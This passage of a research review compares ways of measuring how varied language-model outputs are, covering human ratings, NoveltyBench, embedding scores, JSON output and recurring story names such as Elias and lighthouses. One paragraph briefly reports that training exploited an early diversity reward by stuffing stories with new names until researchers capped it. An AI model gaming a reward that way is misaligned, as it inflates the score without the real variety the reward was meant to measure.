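Tevet and Berant used three writing tasks: ending a story after its first four sentences, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a line from its first three words. In their content test, crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making them as different as possible in content and structure. Each worker then chose one of the five and rephrased it five times, keeping the content the same. The original responses formed a varied set and the rephrasings a narrow set, with 100 sets of each kind per task. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the narrow set has five ways of saying "not much", while the varied set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set.

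In a second test, GPT-2 and another small language model wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Neither model had any preference tuning. Workers rated 200 of these sets for each task.

The table shows how closely each score followed the variety that Tevet and Berant had put into the sets of responses. The numbers are Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The embedding score is the average distance between the responses' embeddings.

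| What varied | Scored by | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | People | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| | Embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| | distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Content, with wording matched | People | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| | Embeddings | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| | distinct-n | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Temperature | People | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
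| | Embeddings | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The correlation of 0.85 for story endings is close to the highest possible, unless many sets had tied ratings. Half of the sets are varied and half are narrow, so even ratings that separated the halves perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.87. With the best cut-off, people's average ratings sorted 95% of the story sets correctly, compared with 77% for distinct-n and 50% for guessing.

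The varied sets also had somewhat more varied wording, which distinct-n could detect. Tevet and Berant therefore collected more sets and selected a group in which the varied and narrow sets had about the same distinct-n scores, so that distinct-n could not separate them. People still told the two kinds apart better than embeddings did on all three tasks.

The content test was easy in one respect, because most responses were a single sentence and the narrow sets were plain paraphrases. It is harder to recognise the same plot in five long stories with different names and settings.

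When temperature controlled the variety, distinct-n did better than people. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mainly changes the form of a text, and that people respond less to form than to content. It may also be that high temperatures produce nonsensical sentences, whose new words raise distinct-n but which readers may not count as new ideas. In one story, a man sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, seven of the model's ten endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings included "It was a scary meal for wet clothes."

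Raters also had trouble separating form from content. When Tevet and Berant asked about content only, the correlations hardly changed, so people seem to think mainly of content when they hear "diversity". When asked about form only, raters still tended to rate sets with varied content higher. The correlation for replies was 0.56, well above the 0.34 for distinct-n, which suggests that differences in content influenced their ratings of form.

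For replies in the temperature test, rating the similarity of each pair of responses gave a lower correlation (0.74) than rating the whole set (0.81) and cost three times as much. The comparison is not exact, because the pairs came from sets of five responses and the whole sets had ten. Still, the result suggests that the paired ratings in the verbalized sampling study were not the most sensitive test of what people can notice.

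### Exact repeats

Repetition explains part of what the raters noticed. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, re-examined the model-written sets while testing a new diversity measure. Of the 203 story sets with human ratings, 118 (58.1%) contained at least one exact duplicate, as did 53 of the 203 reply sets and 35 of the 203 three-word sets.

The more unique responses a set had, the more diverse people found it. The correlation was 0.82 for stories, 0.68 for three-word prompts and 0.62 for replies. For stories, the number of unique responses therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in ratings.

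Raters evidently noticed differences in meaning as well as exact copies. In the 85 story sets without any duplicates, Ba and colleagues found that four embedding-based measures still correlated with the human ratings, at 0.53 to 0.63 depending on the measure and the embedding model. Sets with many duplicates are probably repetitive in other ways too, because a low temperature produces near-copies as well as exact ones. But on the original story sets, a score can closely match human ratings mostly by detecting repeated sentences. That ability is of little use with current models, which seldom write the same story word for word.

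### Badly written stories seem less varied

In pilots with graduate students in language processing, Tevet and Berant noticed that people gave a varied set a low diversity rating when the responses were bad. They published no figures for this, but because of it they had workers in the main study first rate the quality of one response, then read an instruction to ignore quality when rating diversity. The pilots also showed that people struggle to judge more than ten responses at once.

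In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) report figures that fit this pattern. Their method, DivLM, trains a model to write more varied short stories. They first train the base model further on fiction and restore its ability to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning on groups of ten stories written to the same prompt. A judge model labels each story with one of nine genres, one of three tones and one of three styles, and lists its named entities, such as characters and places. A story's diversity reward is higher when the labels in its group are evenly spread (for tone, ideally four stories in one and three in each of the others) and when few other stories in the group share its named entities. Stories that fall below a minimum standard of quality receive no diversity reward.

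Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared DivLM with DQO and Diversified DPO, two other methods that train for diversity. They applied all three to Llama 3.1 8B. Three people read sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts and gave each set one score for quality and one for diversity. The automatic scores in the table come from a separate test with 100 prompts and ten stories per prompt.

| | DQO | Diversified DPO | DivLM |
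|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, rated by people (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 1.79 | 4.02 |
| Diversity, rated by people (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 2.95 | 3.87 |
| Quality, automatic (0 to 1) | 0.983 | 0.534 | 0.990 |
| Diversity of genre, tone, style and names (0 to 1) | 0.380 | 0.638 | 0.705 |
| Embedding distance (0 to 1) | 0.135 | 0.236 | 0.226 |
| Complete stories | 98.3% | 1.7% | 98.5% |

People's ratings and the automatic diversity score put the three methods in the same order but space them differently. Diversified DPO is 79% of the way from DQO to DivLM on the automatic score, but only 12% of the way in people's ratings. By embedding distance, it is the most diverse of the three.

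The likely reason is that almost none of its stories were complete. Many also contained remarks from outside the story, such as comments to the user. The automatic score does not account for either problem. A sombre fantasy and a funny detective story with different characters count as diverse even if both break off halfway. Someone who reads five fragments has no endings to compare and may not feel that they have read five different stories. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that poor quality made people less willing to give a high diversity score.

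It's also possible that the raters were right, and that the fragments differed less in plot than their labels implied. The study did not count plots, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Wrong labels are a less likely cause, because in a check on 100 stories the judge model agreed with people on genre, tone and style about as often as people agreed with each other (85.4% and 84.8% of the time), although there is no separate figure for Diversified DPO.

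Perceived diversity did not depend only on quality. People rated the stories from Diversified DPO more than two points lower for quality than those from DQO, but slightly higher for diversity. The difference in diversity is small, and the ratings may be noisy. Tevet and Berant needed ten ratings per set and 200 sets for stable results, whereas this study had three ratings per set and 30 sets for each method.

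People rated DivLM's stories as more varied than DQO's, by about one point out of five. But DivLM's training rewarded new genres, tones, styles and names, and a model can change all of these while keeping the same plot. The ratings do not show whether readers saw five different plots or the same plot in five settings.

Training can exploit a score of this kind. In an early version of the reward, the score for names depended on the average share of other stories in which a story's names appeared, so adding new names to a story diluted the effect of a repeated one. Training with this version raised the average number of different named entities per group of ten stories from 28, in the original Llama model, to 62. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos then capped the number of names that could count in a story's favour, which lowered the average to 26 and also reduced repetition.

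### When nonsense counts as variety

In DivLM's case, people penalised bad writing that didn't affect the automatic score. Some measures even give bad writing higher scores. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 diversity measures on sets of four sentences. Each sentence had to make sense and use the same few concepts, such as a dog, a walk and a park. They then deliberately damaged some sets. The table gives average scores for sentences from GPT-4 Turbo, with Self-BLEU reversed so that a higher number always means more diverse.

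| Set of four sentences | Reversed Self-BLEU | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 79.5 | 26.8 |
| One sentence, two paraphrases of it and one other | 63.3 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary sentences with the words in random order | 96.8 | 27.6 |
| Grammatical sentences that make no sense | 81.0 | 42.0 |

Shuffling the words raises reversed Self-BLEU almost to its maximum of 100 without adding any new ideas, because random word order breaks up the sequences the sentences shared. Shuffling barely changes embedding distance, but nonsense raises it steeply. Embedding distance is therefore unreliable for comparing the diversity of a set that makes sense with that of one that doesn't.

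Zhang, Peng and Bollegala nevertheless recommend embedding-based measures, because these did well when the two sets being compared were equally good or equally bad. They counted how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o, their reference, about which set was more diverse. For pairs of good sets, Self-BLEU agreed 73.5% of the time and an embedding-based Vendi score agreed 80.2% of the time. For pairs of bad sets, the figures were 27.6% and 81.1%. Self-BLEU did worse than chance on the bad sets, probably because it rated the more scrambled set as more diverse.

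That result depends partly on the instructions, since the researchers had told GPT-4o not to treat nonsense as diversity. Its choices matched those of five trained annotators 80.6% of the time, but only on good sets, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. When asked which of two sets was more diverse, GPT-4o chose the second in 87% of pairs, even when the order was random. The researchers avoided this bias by asking for a separate score for each set and averaging five attempts.

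Tevet and Berant told their raters to ignore quality, while Zhang, Peng and Bollegala told their judge model not to count nonsense. These instructions define diversity differently. Someone studying the range of a model's outputs may want quality ignored, while someone who needs five usable ideas will want nonsense excluded. Without instructions, each rater has to choose a definition, and the average rating mixes the two.

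### Lists of films, books and recipes

Researchers who study recommendation systems have also compared people's impressions with computed diversity. Their lists consist of finished products such as films, so bad writing is not a factor. In *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022) ran four studies with 531 participants in total. They used lists of seven films or recipes because they thought longer lists would be too demanding. They measured the average similarity between all pairs of items in a list, which is the reverse of the mean pairwise distance for texts.

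In the first film study, Jesse and colleagues computed similarity from patterns in how people had rated the films. The two lists with the lowest similarity, 0.37 and 0.41, received diversity ratings of 4.05 and 4.12 out of 5. A list with a similarity of 0.46 received 3.17, and a list of related Batman films, at 0.51, received 2.37. People clearly noticed the two most uniform lists, but they did not rate the most diverse list above the next one. Across all nine lists in the study, computed similarity and perceived diversity had a moderate correlation of −0.39. They also found that a similarity measure that matches people's impressions in one domain may not work in another.

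Presentation may also affect how diverse a list seems. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites earlier research in which the order of items significantly affected perceived diversity. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which changing the page layout increased perceived diversity. In the film study by Jesse and colleagues, the average diversity rating was 4.14 when similar films were placed together and 3.94 when the same films were spread out. The effect of order, if there is one, was small and the opposite of what they expected.

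Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024) measured how large a difference in diversity has to be before people notice it, in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*. They generated lists of eight films or books for each of 216 participants, based on what that person liked. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled how much weight the system gave to diversity instead of relevance. Participants arranged three lists, shown side by side, from least to most diverse.

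When one list had a low setting and the other a high one, participants put them in the expected order 70% of the time. When both had medium settings, they did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Their judgments correlated slightly more strongly with the settings when they saw the lists side by side (0.30) than on successive screens (0.26).

When participants in another task picked the most diverse of three lists, relevance affected their choice. In 61% of comparisons, they picked the list that the system had estimated to be less relevant to them. Lower estimated relevance predicted their choices as well as the best of the six diversity measures did. Dokoupil and colleagues suspect that people partly confuse lower relevance with diversity.

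This is the opposite of what happened with stories, where lower quality made a set seem less varied. But a less relevant film is only further from what the person usually watches, not worse. A third of the participants said that diverse recommendations meant items very different from those they already knew, and by that definition an unfamiliar list really is more diverse. Human ratings are therefore good evidence of exact repeats and large differences in content. For finer comparisons, they are reliable only if the sets are about equally good and the raters agree on what diversity means.

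## Benchmarks that count the answers a person would call different

People struggle to rate the diversity of more than about ten texts at once, but they can more easily decide whether two answers are the same. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected such decisions, trained a classifier to imitate them, and used a program to count the different answers.

### From pairs of answers to a count

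NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 that ask for random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many right answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing ("Tell me a riddle") or opinions ("What's the best car to get in 2023?"). The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected them for allowing several valid answers, and its choices matched human labels 85% of the time in a check of 100 prompts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) points out that NoveltyBench prompts are deliberately simple and often produce short answers with little room to vary.

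Zhang and colleagues call two answers functionally different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as the same. According to the paper, one member of the team labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by this rule. The team trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the remaining 100. It matched the human labels better than BLEU and similar scores did, but the paper gives its accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

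To score a model, the program takes ten answers in order and compares each with one randomly chosen member of every existing class. The answer joins the first class that the classifier accepts, or starts a new class if the classifier accepts none. The number of classes is the distinct score, which is unrelated to distinct-n despite the similar name.

Classifier errors raise low scores and lower high ones. If the classifier were wrong about a random fifth of pairs, a model that gave the same answer ten times would score about 2 on average, and a model that gave ten different answers would score about 5.5. The real errors can't fit this assumption exactly, because one model averaged 6.74, but small differences between models still deserve little weight.

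A model could also score well by writing ten different bad answers, so the benchmark has a utility score that includes quality. It assumes an impatient user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p = 0.8. For k answers,

$$\text{utility}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,n_i\,u_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p^{\,i-1}}{1+p+\dots+p^{\,k-1}}$$

Here n_i is 1 if answer i starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, so a repeat adds nothing to the score, however well written it is. The quality of answer i, u_i, is a score from 1 to 10 given by a reward model. The weights w_i decrease with each answer and sum to 1.

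### Ten names for a horse

One of the prompts asks for a name for a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. GPT-4o gave the first five answers below, and the other five are invented to complete the set. Suppose every answer has a quality of 8 and spelling does not matter.

| Position | Name | New? | Weight | Contribution to utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silver Mist | yes | 0.224 | 1.79 |
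| 2 | Silvermist | no | 0.179 | 0 |
| 3 | Silvermist | no | 0.143 | 0 |
| 4 | Luna Cascade | yes | 0.115 | 0.92 |
| 5 | Luna Mist | yes | 0.092 | 0.73 |
| 6 | Silver Mist | no | 0.073 | 0 |
| 7 | Luna Mist | no | 0.059 | 0 |
| 8 | Storm | yes | 0.047 | 0.38 |
| 9 | Silvermist | no | 0.038 | 0 |
| 10 | Silver Mist | no | 0.030 | 0 |

The distinct score is 4 and the utility is 3.82. Ten different names would have a utility of 8, and one name repeated ten times would have 1.79. Utility also depends on order, because the imagined user often stops before the eighth answer. If the four different names had come first, the utility would have been 5.29.

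### People and models

For a human baseline, eight of the researchers each answered all 100 prompts they had written. They named the filly Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. They also recommended eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. As a group, the eight gave more varied answers than most of the leading models.

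Zhang and colleagues regard this as a low estimate of human diversity, since all eight people worked or studied at the same institution. But the eight were building a diversity benchmark, which may have discouraged obvious answers. The baseline also compares eight people with one model sampled eight times. One person would probably recommend the same car every time, and the paper does not settle whether users want a model to behave like one consistent adviser or like a crowd.

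The main test covered 20 chat models, with ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. The table shows some of the results. In the Llama and Gemma names, the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
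| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.11 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.27 | 2.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.50 | 1.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.36 | 1.76 |

Larger models in a family often gave fewer distinct answers, but the largest Llama and GPT-4o were exceptions. The smallest Llama gave the most distinct answers but had low utility, so much of its variety was of little use. Gemma 2 2B did well on both measures. When Zhang and colleagues set the user's patience to zero, so that only one answer counted, the larger Llama and Gemma models did better than the smaller ones, but their advantage shrank as patience increased. The study did not test base models, so it does not show how much of the narrowness came from tuning.

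These models date from 2024, but *UnpredictaBench* (2026) found a similar gap between variety and usefulness in a newer group. Llama 3.2 1B again had the highest distinct score and ranked near the bottom on utility, while the much larger Nemotron-3 Super 120B led overall. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports only a weak negative correlation (−0.32) between models' NoveltyBench results and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

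Counting distinct answers also ignores whether each one occurs as often as it should. GPT-4o's five printed die rolls (14, 17, 15, 17 and 13) include four distinct answers, but five rolls of a fair die fall within a range this narrow only about 1% of the time. UnpredictaBench measures how closely a model's samples match a required distribution, and its scores had a slight negative correlation with the distinct score (−0.21).

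Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways to get more variety from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Paraphrasing the prompt and instructing the model to give each user a novel answer both helped only a little. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one raised all three models to roughly the human level. Like verbalized sampling, this works because the model can take its other answers into account, so it doesn't help separate users who each ask once. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) raised GPT-4o mini's distinct score by 28% with another method that adds material to the prompt.

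### Repetition within and between models

NoveltyBench tests each model separately. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also asked whether different models give the same answers. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, such as requests for a motto, a story or a tip for managing a team. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 queries from more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

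Repetition was measured by the cosine similarity of embeddings, which is 1 for embeddings pointing in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. When a single model answered the same query repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between answers from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", although models from one company may well share training data. In a separate test with 42 models, paraphrasing the query reduced similarity only from 0.821 to 0.781.

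These numbers look high because Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to unrelated queries, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. They note that this comparison shows the scale and is not a matched baseline. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A language model labelled the ideas in answers to 15 queries, and a clustering program grouped the answers to 50 queries.

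| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language at about the same length. But some repetition remains. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of same-query pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

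Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers of 25 models to each query, took the 50 most similar answers, and found that these came from about eight models on average. If the models did not overlap at all, the 50 answers would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if the models were indistinguishable, the answers would come from about 22. An average of eight indicates some overlap, but nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

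### Scoring answers that people like equally

Jiang and colleagues also examined whether reward models and judge models recognise when several answers are equally good. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs. They correlated the average human rating with the scores of six reward models and two judge models, with each judge using two sets of criteria.

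| Answers compared | Reward models | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| The 40% closest in human rating, across all queries | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| The 40% closest in human rating, within each query | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| The 60 with the most varied human ratings | 0.175 | 0.276 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that these models track people less well when answers are similar in quality or when tastes differ. Part of the drop for similar answers is expected, because differences between nearly equal ratings are largely chance and would lower even a perfect scorer's correlation. The drop was also much smaller when the researchers selected similar answers within each query. The result for differing tastes is uncertain too. When disagreement was measured by the share of raters outside the majority, the reward models' correlation for the 60 most disputed answers was 0.322, almost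 the same as for all answers.

The pairs are closer to what happens in preference tuning, because both answers respond to the same query. NoveltyBench uses one of the six reward models to measure quality. That model's scores had a correlation with people's preferences of 0.158 for all pairs and 0.027 for the 60% of pairs that people found most alike in quality. NoveltyBench averages over many prompts, so much of this noise should cancel out. The noise can do more harm in training, because a weak KL penalty magnifies small differences in reward.

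### Answers that software receives

Programs often ask language models for structured data instead of ordinary text, commonly in JSON, which labels each value, as in {"word": "oak"}. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) tested in July 2026 whether the format changes the answer. The test used 30 prompts such as "Name a tree" and one that said only "Pick a word". Each of the 44 models answered every prompt four times in chat, where it was told to reply in one word, and four times in JSON.

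| | Chat | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "serendipity" for "Pick a word" | 41% | 64% |
| Different words for "Pick a word" | 52 | 36 |
| Average surprisal, all prompts (bits) | 1.80 | 1.58 |
| Different answers per sample, within a model | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Surprisal measures how rare a model's answers are among those of the other 43 models. The drop from 1.80 to 1.58 bits means the typical answer's frequency among the other models rose from about 29% to 33%. In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer stayed the same, and JSON mostly made it more common.

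Taken individually, only six of the 44 models changed by a statistically significant amount, and all six moved towards the common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed most, from 2.63 bits to 1.32. But the format can change a model's usual answer without making it more typical. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 always output cerulean in JSON and never in chat.

People usually form their impression of a model in chat, which can mislead them about the answers a program will get. Suppose a company tries several models in chat, likes the range of their suggestions, and then builds a program that collects suggestions from all of them in JSON. The models' suggestions will tend to overlap more than they did in chat, and nobody may notice because each one still looks reasonable. Someone who uses a single model will usually lose less variety, since variety within each model hardly changed on average.

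The format itself does not seem to be the whole cause. XML narrowed the answers about as much as JSON, but YAML and CSV had no significant effect over all the prompts. Asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Forcing the output to be valid JSON narrowed the answers hardly more than asking for JSON did. Parikh suspects that training models to use software tools, which often involves JSON and XML, is largely responsible. The study tried only one wording for each format. It also tested only one-word answers, so the effect on longer suggestions may differ.

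### How finely to draw "same"

It is usually clear whether two one-word answers are the same. With longer answers, the score depends heavily on the rule for deciding which answers are equivalent. Even the ten names for the filly can score quite differently under different rules.

| Rule for "same" | Distinct names | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Identical spelling | 5 | 5.25 |
| Same name, however spelled | 4 | 3.82 |
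| Any word in common | 3 | 3.09 |

Counting "Silvermist" as a different name from "Silver Mist" raises the utility by more than a third, because the new spelling appears early in the list. NoveltyBench excludes trivial changes like this by counting an answer as different only if the user would benefit from seeing it. Harder cases remain open, because the benefit depends on the user. After "Silver Mist", "Luna Mist" would help someone who dislikes only "Silver", but not someone who dislikes misty names.

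Similarity also doesn't always divide answers into neat classes. "Luna Mist" shares a word with "Silver Mist" and another with "Luna Cascade", but those two share none. Suppose "Luna Mist" comes first and "Silver Mist" joins its class. "Luna Cascade" then joins too if the program happens to compare it with "Luna Mist", but starts a new class if the program picks "Silver Mist". *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* uses the NoveltyBench classifier but compares each answer with all the earlier ones. This removes the random choice but gives each answer more chances to match, so scores from the two methods are not directly comparable.

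A dispute over metaphors shows how much the unit of counting matters. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to "Write a metaphor about time" formed two main clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. The labels were a river for 80.5% and a weaver for 13.6%. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%, so only the river formed a large group.

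Schaeffer and colleagues found that the effective number of metaphors in the newer answers was 6.23. But 132 of the answers listed several metaphors, and many of the rare ones appeared only in those lists. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. Which number is relevant depends on whether a user wants a list to choose from or a single metaphor.

Whether a change in prompt looks effective can also depend on the measure. For 12 topics, Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The effective number of dimensions over which the embeddings spread rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea became less common, but the labelling model also failed to classify many more answers than before. The embeddings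 alone would suggest that the models had far more ideas, when much of the change may have been in the imagery.

Comparing models with people under the same rule would help, because a rule that is too fine or too coarse affects both counts. It would also show whether the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time, dominates because of training or because people favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

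## Short stories: what repeats, and what readers notice when they compare

Researchers can use existing novels and web forums as a human baseline for short stories, without recruiting people. Hamilton and Mimno used both to judge how unusual their 20,000 generated stories were. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. The researchers then searched one model's training data for the source of those words.

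### Eleven words

The stories came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers. Hamilton and Mimno used a fifth model, GPT-5.4-nano, to extract each story's settings and its characters' first names and professions. They checked that every extracted phrase occurred in the story, then split the phrases into single words. For each story, they kept the name, profession and setting that were most common across the collection, and they dropped words that fewer than half of the models had used. This left 71 names, 345 professions and 247 locations.

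They then shortened the list with changepoint analysis, a statistical method that finds where a curve bends. The curve showed how many stories the most common words covered, and they cut the list where further words added few new stories. The eleven remaining words are the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the location "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. Together with the next 50 words, they cover 98% of the stories.

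The 88.3% figure is high partly because the researchers chose the eleven words for being common in these same stories. In 272,600 human stories from a Reddit writing forum, none of the words appears in more than 0.39% of stories, and the eleven shares add up to 1.4%. A stricter test would find the eleven words that cover the most human stories and compare that coverage with 88.3%. The Reddit stories were also written for many different prompts, while the models received five versions of the same bare request. Still, neither the choice of words nor the difference in prompts is likely to explain why a lighthouse appears in half of the models' stories and in 0.09% of the human ones.

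The models share the lighthouse more than they share the names. The table shows how often each word occurs per million words.

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

The usual character name is Elias in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. Claude rarely uses any of these names, but 56% of its stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

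### The search for a source

Of the four models, only Olmo 3 has public training data. Hamilton and Mimno trained a small classifier to find the fiction in its web pages and its tuning data (used for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning). In a test, about a quarter of the passages the classifier labelled as fiction were not fiction. The table gives rates per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Web fiction | Fiction in tuning data | Olmo's own stories |
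|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The tuning data come closer to explaining Olmo's habits than novels or web pages, where "Elara" hardly occurs. Of the 78,958 stories in the tuning data, about 3,000 (3.8%) include one of the eleven words. The share is 3.0% in the supervised data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The three names also have the same order of frequency in the tuning data as in Olmo's stories.

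The words are more concentrated in the data for the later stages, but this does not prove that those stories caused the repetition, because Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without them. They also counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, so it does little to promote a name that is equally common in both. Frequency in the tuning data also does not explain which words Olmo repeats most. "Mayor" is almost three times as common there as "lighthouse", yet Olmo writes "lighthouse" about seven times as often.

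Some of the words may have come from another language model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer in nearly half of Olmo 3's DPO pairs. If those answers contain many of the lighthouses, Olmo learned them from Qwen, but that wouldn't explain where Qwen got them.

Hamilton and Mimno offer a conjectural explanation, which they leave for others to test. Much of the fiction in the tuning data is fan fiction about existing characters, and some has crude humour or adult content. If tuning teaches a model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, a lighthouse keeper called Elias may be among the safest options left. A simpler possibility is that most stories in the data answer requests that already specify the characters and setting. The eleven words could then be much more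 common in answers to a bare "Write a story" than the overall figure of 3.8% suggests.

The result also bears on typicality bias, the idea that raters' preference for familiar text narrows a model's outputs. That preference does not easily explain why a model would repeat a name that is almost absent from novels and web fiction. Small, arbitrary differences in reward, magnified by training, fit the result better. But the name might still be common in a base model's answers to "Write a story", and Hamilton and Mimno did not sample the base model.

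### What a reader of three stories sees

A rater who reads one story cannot see any repetition. Suppose that the rater instead reads three stories, drawn independently from the 20,000. Each has a 0.512 chance of containing a lighthouse, so the chance that at most one of them does is

$$0.488^3 + 3 \times 0.512 \times 0.488^2 \approx 0.116 + 0.366 = 0.482$$

About 48% of such readers would therefore not see a lighthouse in more than one story, even though half of all the stories have one. The name Elias appears in 26.5% of stories, and 83% of these readers would not see it in more than one.

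Most people use one model at a time, however, and the pooled rate is a poor guide to any single model. If two models put a lighthouse in 90% of their stories and two others did so in 12%, the pooled rate would still be 51%. Among people who read three stories from one model, 3% of the first pair's readers would miss the repetition, compared with 96% of the second pair's. Claude Haiku's readers have a better chance than most of noticing repetition, since 59% of those who read three of its stories would see the same title at least twice.

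Some people read far more than three stories. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved some kind of fiction. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of it, and some of them asked for versions of the same story for months. One user returned in more than 30 conversations to a news editor called Meredith Lexington who travels back to 1994. These readers ask for most of the repetition they see. Their prompts already supply the names and the plot, so the model has few chances to use a name like Elias. Gupta and colleagues think many of these users enjoy the repetition, so a reader who notices it may not consider it a fault.

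### Which of two stories is closer to a third

The plot of a story can vary independently of its setting, so two stories about lighthouses can have quite different plots. D K and Hatzel therefore left out everything that Hamilton and Mimno had counted. They told readers to ignore names, settings, style and length, and to compare only themes, the course of events and outcomes.

For each of 44 prompts from the Reddit writing forum, D K and Hatzel took two human stories of 200 to 300 words, each with at least 100 upvotes. The two writers had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither had much time to borrow from the other. Each of ten models also wrote two stories per prompt. The models included large commercial ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and three versions of a small Olmo 3 model from successive stages of tuning.

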